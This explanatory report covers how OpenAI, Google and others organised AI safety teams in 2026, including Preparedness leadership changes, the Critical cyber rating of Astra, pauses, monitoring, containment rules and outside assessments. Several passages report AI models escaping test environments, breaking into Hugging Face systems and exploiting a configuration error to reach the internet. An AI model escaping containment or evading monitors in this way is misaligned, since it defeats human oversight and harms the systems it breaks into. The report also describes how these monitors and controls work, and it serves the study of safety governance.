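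Who receives the test results also matters. When King promised that Google would hold back a dangerous model, the laboratory where she worked ran both the tests and the forum that approved releases. If DeepMind still runs that forum, the weapons testers must now take their objections to another division, much as Google's ethics researchers had to before 2024.

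## OpenAI's safety and preparedness teams in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president of research, which moved its testers closer to the people training its models. Two months later, Google moved its weapons testers in the other direction, out of the laboratory that builds Gemini. At the end of July, the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team changed jobs, and OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded the team. A week into August, OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its safety framework for the first time.

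### Three risks and two thresholds

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. In the 2025 version, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model crosses the High threshold if it could make existing ways of causing such harm more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it could create new ones. OpenAI defines these thresholds separately for each of the three areas of risk it tracks.

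| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a dangerous new kind of threat, or does all the work without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that limit large cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
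| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold over 2024 for several months |

The cyber thresholds are the easiest to test, because staff can give a model a well-defended practice system and see whether it breaks in. Nobody can safely find out whether a beginner could make a biological weapon with a model's help, so testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and must judge what the results mean. The speed test for self-improvement can confirm a problem only after it has lasted for months. Much therefore depends on the testers' judgement and on how seriously managers take it.

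OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025 and now handles it mainly through its usage rules, while Google includes harmful manipulation in its list of risks. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not add much to the overall risk, and it must announce the change.

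In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. According to this document, it overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which still sets the company's own approach, including where that approach goes further than the law. Some of this work had therefore become a legal duty by the time of the reorganisation, and OpenAI could not end it just by closing a team.

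### Who tests, who advises and who decides

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, described the company's safety teams when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reported that he listed a safety systems team, which worked on guardrails and evaluations, and a Preparedness team, which dealt with the Preparedness Framework. He also listed teams for alignment, investigations, and the written rules on how models should behave.

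The first two groups overlapped. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also worked on tests for dangerous abilities, according to The Next Web. So Preparedness probably never did all of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk, even before July.

When automated tests give a worrying result, testers check it with slower methods, such as sessions with outside experts. The testers report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal OpenAI panel that Sandhini Agarwal led by April 2025. A spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed.

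Kolter's committee can also delay a release, even if the chief executive, who normally decides, ignores the panel's advice. OpenAI granted this authority in September 2024, when it made the committee an independent committee of the board, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

### The heads of Preparedness

The Preparedness team had changed leaders several times before 2026. Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist on leave from MIT, became its first head in October 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a research project and put Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng in charge. Weng left the company that November, and Quiñonero Candela had stepped down by April 2025. OpenAI then seems to have had no head of preparedness until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. He held the post for about five months.

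Frequent changes like these can make it hard for staff to know who is responsible for a promise. One former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised and whether anyone had done it. This is one anonymous account, but it is consistent with the short tenures of most of the team's leaders.

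OpenAI's preparedness work continued without a separate head of preparedness. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, the company described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and consulting outside experts. Agarwal's panel could evidently run much of the process without one.

### Safety moves under research

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led safety systems since 2024. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke as interim head while the company looked for a permanent one.

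The Next Web called Glaese's role newly created, but Weng had held the same title for about three months in 2024. The outlet also noted that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. Weng left too soon for anyone to learn much from the first attempt.

Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He had good reason, because the Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. When testers first see a model a few days before launch, there is little time to fix the problems they find. Working with the developers from the start lets testers design tests while the model is still in training.

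A month later, OpenAI gave another reason for involving them early, though not in defense of the merger. It wrote that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grew as the models became more capable. A launch review comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training.

But a role in shaping decisions does not necessarily include the authority to refuse. In the passages reporters quoted, Chen did not say what would happen if Jain wanted to delay a model and Glaese did not. He also did not promise more compute for safety staff, though Jan Leike's complaint in 2024 had included a shortage of it.

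Other leaders left besides Heidecke. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, left in July, and Axios reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year in the job. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI that year, including the heads of revenue and applications. At least one of the twelve left because of illness. The safety departures were part of much wider turnover, so they are weak evidence that the merger drove people out.

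### Was Preparedness disbanded?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and assigned its subject areas, such as biological and cyber risk, to senior staff in existing teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the company had described the change as part of a "streamlining process" before its stock market listing. On 18 August a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

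According to both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, and Scandinaro gave up the leadership of Preparedness. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Engadget originally reported staff cuts, but The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

The reports disagree about whether the specialists still belong to one team. After hearing from OpenAI, Engadget understood that Scandinaro's move was the only change. If so, Preparedness has the same members as before but no head, much as in most of 2025. If the Financial Times was right, Preparedness's members now belong to several other teams and have only their subject in common. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article on 18 August.

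Preparedness no longer seems to have its own leader, because Jain leads safety as a whole and OpenAI has not named anyone below her who is responsible for all three risks. OpenAI has also not said how many people remain in the team or whether they still share a budget. The public evidence may not support calling the team "disbanded", since it survived an earlier vacancy. But the structure OpenAI described in its denial is closer to three specialist groups than to the team Scandinaro ran.

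This matters most for dangers that span more than one risk area. For example, a model good at both cyber attacks and AI research might be able to interfere with the training of its successor, which neither ability alone would allow. Specialists who each assess only their own area could miss such a danger. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group can still combine the findings, but both have other duties.

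Jain's position is also unclear. OpenAI called her interim head in July and "our head of safety" in August. The spokesperson may have meant that she now had the job permanently, or may have left out "interim".

### The first Critical model

On 6 August, soon after the new arrangement began, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. The company was already on alert because in July some of its other models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

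OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. This partial pause was probably consistent with the framework, because the company listed new controls in the same announcement and had not yet concluded that Astra was over the threshold.

On 18 August, the day of its denial about Preparedness, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested safeguards in smaller runs.

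TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* includes two outside views of the August pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed it and argued that a company should pause until it meets a safety standard rather than for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom said the effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

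The delay to Astra was short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The public launch came less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning. Its staff may have prepared well, or the company may have set too low a standard for the safeguards. Outsiders would need to see the Safety Advisory Group's advice to judge.

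The Next Web noted the awkward timing of OpenAI's restraint in August, which came just after the company had broken up the team most closely associated with such restraint, but added that this did not prove a connection. The sequence is also less clear-cut because OpenAI had already paused some research immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, before the team's reported end.

The same events also don't show that safety staff now had enough influence to stop work on a major model, though supporters of the merger could argue that they do. The framework dated from 2025 and would have required much the same response under Scandinaro. The people who tested Astra had probably designed many of their tests before July. After the incident at Hugging Face, almost any management would have had reason to be careful, especially one preparing to sell shares to the public.

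The incident began before OpenAI reorganised, so it is not evidence against the new structure. It may reflect a flaw in the old one, but OpenAI had not been monitoring all of its training runs and tests, and a gap like that can exist under any structure.

A better test would be a case in which the testers wanted to stop and the research leaders wanted to continue. No such disagreement over Astra is publicly known. Both groups may have been equally worried by then, in which case it would hardly have mattered who reported to whom.

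### The September pause

In its August post, OpenAI also set rules for responding to alarms. Monitoring software alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Normally, someone who wants to stop an expensive training run has to persuade others that the danger is real. Under the August rule, the work stops unless someone can show that there is no danger. This gives a junior safety researcher a much better chance of stopping a run, whoever heads the reporting line.

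OpenAI soon had to use its new system when, on 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, gives the company's account of the response. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two further barriers.

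The detection was quick, but the stop was much slower than the August rule seems to require, if the alarm was of the most serious kind. OpenAI has since automated the decision to stop in the clearest cases. Software now pauses the work if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job, and also if the system itself fails.

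In August, The Next Web proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause itself or someone else discovered it. OpenAI did fairly well by that standard, publishing its own account of the September pause and disclosing an unflattering delay. But the test measures openness, and a company can be open about a pause without giving its safety staff more authority.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring on this scale added about 20% to the compute used to run the models being monitored. The company could count this added compute toward its separate 2023 compute pledge, as its executives later interpreted that pledge.

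### The November rules

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, written during the September pause, said that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

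OpenAI set out a fuller system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by employees, and release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

At the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment methods alone are good enough to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, and that the company tests beforehand whether the model tries to get round restrictions and whether monitors can spot bad behaviour.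 Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, and outside groups examine its most capable models.

These rules extend the idea of a launch review to earlier decisions, as Chen had asked in July. They also expand the role of the Safety Advisory Group, which may check decisions at every stage under the oversight of Kolter's committee. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident to the public, and if staff disagree, the panel decides. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October said employees would fear the consequences of speaking up, which would make this right less useful.

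OpenAI has used the reviews to delay products. The company said it held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI did not say how long the delays lasted or who asked for them.

Testing of all three risks also continued. In November EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and High for AI self-improvement. The self-improvement rating suggests that Scandinaro's new subject was important and that his move was not necessarily a demotion. The ratings don't show whether the specialists had as much time or independence as they'd had under him.

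On the day OpenAI published its rules, it was also reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents allegedly escaped from test environments. The state wants a court to order better safeguards. The dates of those incidents might help in judging the reorganisation's effects, but even a rise after July would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI was monitoring far more of its models by then and would have found more escapes.

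### Four outside assessors

OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let outsiders examine some of its work from inside the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar promise. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether monitors would detect it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend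 six weeks reviewing how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat in training. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The terms give the assessors some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removal affects its conclusions. It may publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot.

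This is still less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restricted than an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of the pledge and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil a commitment it made under an accord with the White House. Mowshowitz found this plausible but pointed out that the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

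The difference matters because an employee can follow a problem into another team, while an assessor must stay within an agreed subject. All four are studying alignment, monitoring or the inside of models. None is assigned to find out whether tests for biological or cyber risks have improved since Preparedness lost its leader, or whether Jain's staff can stop a model that Glaese wants to release. An assessor might learn some of this by talking to employees, but OpenAI's rule on conversations would make the findings hard to publish. If the pilots began in mid-November, Transluce should finish around the end of December, and Apollo in March 2027.

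## Separate teams or staff spread through the company: arguments and evidence

In 2026 OpenAI and Google moved safety staff in opposite directions. Both decisions were defensible, because specialists inside a product group and those outside it can each do things the other can't. Researchers have interviewed many people who do this work, but nobody seems to have measured which arrangement leads to safer products.

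### The case for embedded staff

The main argument for embedding staff in product teams is that they can raise concerns early. A product team decides early on what its system is for, which data to train it on and who will use it, and these decisions soon become hard to reverse. A specialist who works with the designers every day can question a choice while it is still being made. A reviewer from outside the team often first sees the product when it is nearly finished, and must then either ask for an unpopular delay or settle for small changes.

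There is some evidence that the timing of ethical review matters. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a study of how companies choose which AI ideas to develop, practitioners assessed several ideas together before anyone built them. They often put ethical risks ahead of other concerns and rejected some ideas mainly because of those risks. A company loses very little by dropping an idea at that stage. But a company can also invite a central team to the first meeting, so the study supports early involvement more than it supports spreading staff through the company.

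Embedded staff also learn how a system works and can use unfinished models without asking another division, which was roughly Sundar Pichai's argument in 2024 and Mark Chen's in 2026. A single team also cannot cover a whole company, as Natasha Crampton argued in defence of Microsoft. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) quotes a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team and said small teams could not keep auditing everything. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up where he worked, although academics had repeatedly criticised that part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He was probably right about the workload, but a manager who doesn't see a problem won't ask for a specialist either.

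### The case for a dedicated team

A dedicated team keeps scarce expertise together. The few people who can test a model for biological risks can check each other's methods and train new colleagues. If a company spreads them across product groups, each may have nobody nearby who can judge the quality of their tests.

A central team can also notice patterns across products. If three groups build on the same model, each may find one odd failure and treat it as a minor bug, while someone who reads all three reports may recognise a flaw in the model itself. Other risks, including many that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied, aren't tied to any particular product.

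Reporting lines also affect how much specialists risk by objecting. Ali and colleagues found that companies tended to judge employees on launches and product metrics, so people put their promotions at risk if they stopped to deal with an ethical concern. An embedded specialist may have to request a delay from the same manager who reviews their performance. A specialist who reports to a different manager can object with less risk to their career.

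However, a separate team can still lack power. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would defend the team if it got in the way of someone's launch. Meta's Responsible Innovation team was also separate, and it could probably only advise. Conversely, a company could embed a tester in the group that trains a model and refuse to release anything without that person's signature. That tester would have more power than most of the teams that companies have dissolved since 2020.

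Companies can also combine a separate team with staff spread through the company, as Microsoft does with a central office and specialists in its business groups. Companies that do this still need a rule for settling disagreements between the office and a business group.

### What staff say in interviews

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). The researchers included Rumman Chowdhury, who later led Twitter's ethics team. They chose people whose work affected real products and left out those who only did research. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

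Most interviewees described employers that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Several said their concerns were heard because they were senior, so a junior colleague with the same warning might have been ignored. When asked about an ideal future, interviewees wanted responsible-AI work built into every stage of product development, and most imagined combining this with a compulsory review before each release.

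At a workshop on the early findings, several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. The attendees were already interested in responsible AI, so their support for a veto is not surprising.

Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, 21 with people who focused on responsible AI and four with people in machine learning who did not. They found that product teams were mostly friendly but were seldom required to act, so ethics staff relied on diplomacy. One found out which members of a product team had the most influence before presenting results to it. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Outcomes varied with the personalities involved, and some ethics staff gave up on teams that showed no interest.

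Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked 16 people at 13 companies what had persuaded their employers to put more into responsible AI. All 16 named publicity, specifically the fear of bad press. Several found it useful to show their managers a list of other companies' failures. But one worked for a company so afraid of criticism that it would not talk publicly about its responsible-AI work. If executives respond mainly to bad press, a team's position in the company may matter less than whether journalists are paying attention.

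The largest review of this research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies mostly described individual enthusiasts who improvised. From 2023, researchers found more specialised jobs, more routine fairness tests and more internal rules. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their industry had become more serious about AI ethics.

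Still, more than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to work within deadlines and budgets that product teams set, which left some with time only for superficial tests. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which might incline them to see progress, but the remaining problems they describe reflect poorly on large technology companies.

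### What reorganisations cost

Because ethics staff depend so much on persuasion, a reorganisation can damage their work even if everyone keeps their job. Several people complained to Ali and colleagues about frequent reorganisations. In the most detailed example, an intern whose team had three bosses in three months could not get information that would have helped him avoid repeating projects the company had already tried. The researchers inferred that reorganisations also broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on.

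That is plausible. Margaret Mitchell's influence on Google's products, for example, came largely from the goodwill of particular engineers. But one internship is weak evidence for a general claim, and the intern described repeated work rather than projects abandoned halfway. Microsoft is a better example of unfinished work, since the last seven members of its ethics and society team said there were too few of them to carry out their plans.

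Reorganisations also disrupt product teams, but a product team's new manager still wants the product, while an ethics specialist's new manager may not know why anyone asked for a fairness test.

### What interviews cannot show

People who agree to these interviews may not be typical. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Rakova and colleagues found people partly through recommendations from earlier interviewees, which can keep a researcher within one professional circle. The direction of the bias is unclear, because the people who refused may have had the worst stories or nothing to complain about.

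A more serious problem is that interviews record what people believe about their influence, which may be wrong, and cannot show whether a product did less harm. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. To compare the two structures properly, a researcher would need a company that embedded its specialists in some divisions and kept them separate in others, along with records of what the specialists changed and what harm reached users. No company appears to have published anything like this.

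Researchers in these studies most often looked at work on fairness testing, documentation and ways of explaining a model's decisions. Their findings may not apply to people who test frontier models for weapons risks, because those people work on harms that have not yet happened and, at some companies, have more formal procedures to support them.

### The lesson of the Columbia disaster

Other industries have had longer to try both arrangements. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) has a chapter on the organisational causes.

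NASA had safety offices, but shuttle programme managers "bought" much of their work, so safety experts depended for their income on the people they were checking. At Johnson Space Center, one manager advised the programme on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was assessing his own work. At Kennedy Space Center, NASA put safety staff inside the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight. The board feared that quality inspectors there would become too familiar with the programme to judge it well, which is also the usual worry about embedded staff at AI companies.

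After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a commission called for NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff still relied on other programmes for money. Frequent reorganisations, meant to make the agency more efficient, then reduced the safety budget.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority that would set engineering standards, approve any exceptions to them and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told the journalist Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

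The board's best example was the US Navy, which had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In the Navy's reactor programme, the engineers responsible for the technical requirements were also responsible for safety, and they did not answer to the managers who controlled budgets and schedules. The board therefore wanted safety experts who knew the machine as well as its builders did but reported to different managers. According to SpaceRef, a later review group thought NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations and cited NASA's new technical authority.

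The shuttle program is most comparable to AI companies in how it allocated resources and granted exceptions to the rules. OpenAI's managers decided how much compute Superalignment received, much as shuttle managers decided how much safety work to fund. OpenAI's chief executive can accept a risk against the advice of the company's safety panel, so the person with the most to gain from a launch can approve an exception.

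The comparison works less well for safety standards. Navy engineers had clear written requirements to enforce, while AI testers are still working out what would count as good evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. A shuttle launch was also a single decision on a known date, whereas a model can do harm during training, while employees use it, or long after release. The Navy's record may owe as much to training and discipline as to its reporting lines. The board picked the Navy because it had succeeded, and did not look for organisations that had independent safety engineers and failed anyway.

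### Internal audit

The nearest equivalent in most large companies is an internal audit team. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains how such a team would work at an AI company. Developers would manage the risks of what they build, and safety specialists would help and challenge them. Auditors, who report to the board and take no part in the daily work, would check whether both groups were managing risk properly. An auditor at NASA would probably not have spotted the danger of loose foam, but might well have reported that a safety manager was reviewing himself.

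A company with good auditors could embed most of its safety specialists in other teams and still have someone independent to tell the board if the specialists were always overruled. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. Recognising it is difficult in a field where few people agree on good practice.

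*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what internal auditors might examine. Auditing a model's dangerous abilities gives the most direct evidence about risk, but it needs scarce experts, can delay a release and soon goes out of date as people find new ways to misuse the model. Auditing who makes decisions, and who can override them, is cheaper and stays valid for longer. This second kind of audit may be more useful for judging a team restructuring, since it would show whether anyone lost the authority to object when the team moved.

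Employees may not speak frankly to auditors, whether internal or external. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons why staff might censor themselves with outside reviewers, including confidentiality agreements and the rewards that everyone shares when a model launches or the company's value rises. Internal auditors would largely avoid the problem of confidentiality agreements, but not that of shared rewards.

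### A worrying test two weeks before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model in two weeks, and an ambiguous test result suggests that the model could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. A proper check would take ten days and require outside experts, a lot of compute and help from the developers. The chief executive decides on releases, subject to oversight by a board committee, as at OpenAI.

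If the testers report to the head of research, she hears about a worrying test result the same day. She can find the compute, tell the developers to help and postpone the launch herself, so she can deal with a real problem faster than anyone else. But she also promised the launch date, and if she decides the result is a fluke, the testers have to go over her head to the chief executive, who will probably ask for her opinion.

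A written record makes a safety result harder to suppress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to document reports to its safety panel and the panel's reasoning, and to let employees request a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. The same assessment gave OpenAI only 25% for its speak-up culture because its policy on raising concerns did not guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation.

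If the testers belong to a policy division, as the team that left DeepMind now does, the head of that division learns of their results first. He has no launch date to protect and can go straight to the chief executive. But he can't order the developers to help, and he may wait several days for access to the latest version of the model. He may also be negotiating with a government over rules for such models, which gives him a reason to keep an alarming result quiet. Unless the company's procedure gives him a vote on the launch, he can only ask for a delay.

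If the testers report to a board committee, its chair hears the result before any manager can soften it, and the committee can delay the launch even if the chief executive objects. But directors usually work part time, and few could judge a biology test without asking the head of research to explain it. Developers might also see the testers as informers and tell them less, which would make problems harder to find.

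Under all three arrangements, much depends on what happens if nobody acts. If the company will release the model unless someone intervenes, the testers have two weeks to find a powerful ally. If it cannot release the model until the testers have resolved the result, the head of research has a strong reason to find them the compute. OpenAI's August 2026 rule on security alarms sets a similar default, and a company could apply it to launches regardless of whom the testers report to.

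### Duties that survive a reorganisation

Companies can still dissolve a safety team, but the law now makes it harder for them to drop its work. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* noted in January 2026 that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds, though others may meet them without disclosing it.

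A large developer must publish a safety framework. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and the internal governance that ensures staff follow the framework. The company can choose its own structure, so it could close a preparedness team and still comply by giving the team's tasks to other people.

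The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). A reorganisation could therefore change who is covered. A biologist who moved from weapons testing to ordinary product research might lose these protections, although more general whistleblower laws would still apply. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the protections overall but welcomes the secure reporting channel and the requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace.

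The EU's code of practice has more to do with structure. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the relevant rules were due to begin in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Gomez and colleagues explain that a signatory must assign and document responsibility for checking how well it manages large-scale risks, and report the results to its board or an equivalent body.

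The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also commits companies to give the people responsible for these risks enough staff, money and compute, and not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities. Jan Leike's complaint about Superalignment also concerned compute. One way to meet the requirements is to have an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development.

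OpenAI signed the code, and in July 2026 it put one vice president in charge of both research and safety. This may not breach the code, since another executive may do the monitoring and the code allows other ways to comply, but European regulators could reasonably ask who does the monitoring.

### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic, which has recruited several of OpenAI's former safety leaders, assigns some safety duties to a named post, which means those duties can outlast any particular team. Under the May 2025 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve important decisions to train or release a model, ensure that safety work had enough resources, and tell the board about serious breaches. Employees could report breaches anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to a board member.

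It does not guarantee independence, though. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic appointed to the post in October 2024, was also a co-founder and chief science officer. In the launch example, his position would have been much closer to the head of research's than to an auditor's. The board above him was more unusual, because Anthropic had given the power to elect directors to a trust with no financial stake in the company.

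Anthropic has also had departures. John Schulman left in February 2025, about six months after joining from OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Dylan Scandinaro left at about the same time to do similar work at OpenAI, running Preparedness. None of these departures shows that Anthropic had broken up a team.

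Anthropic also rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. The change left the officer with a weaker rule to enforce, though it did not require Anthropic to move any safety researchers. Google's reviewers similarly had less to rely on after Google deleted its promise about weapons.
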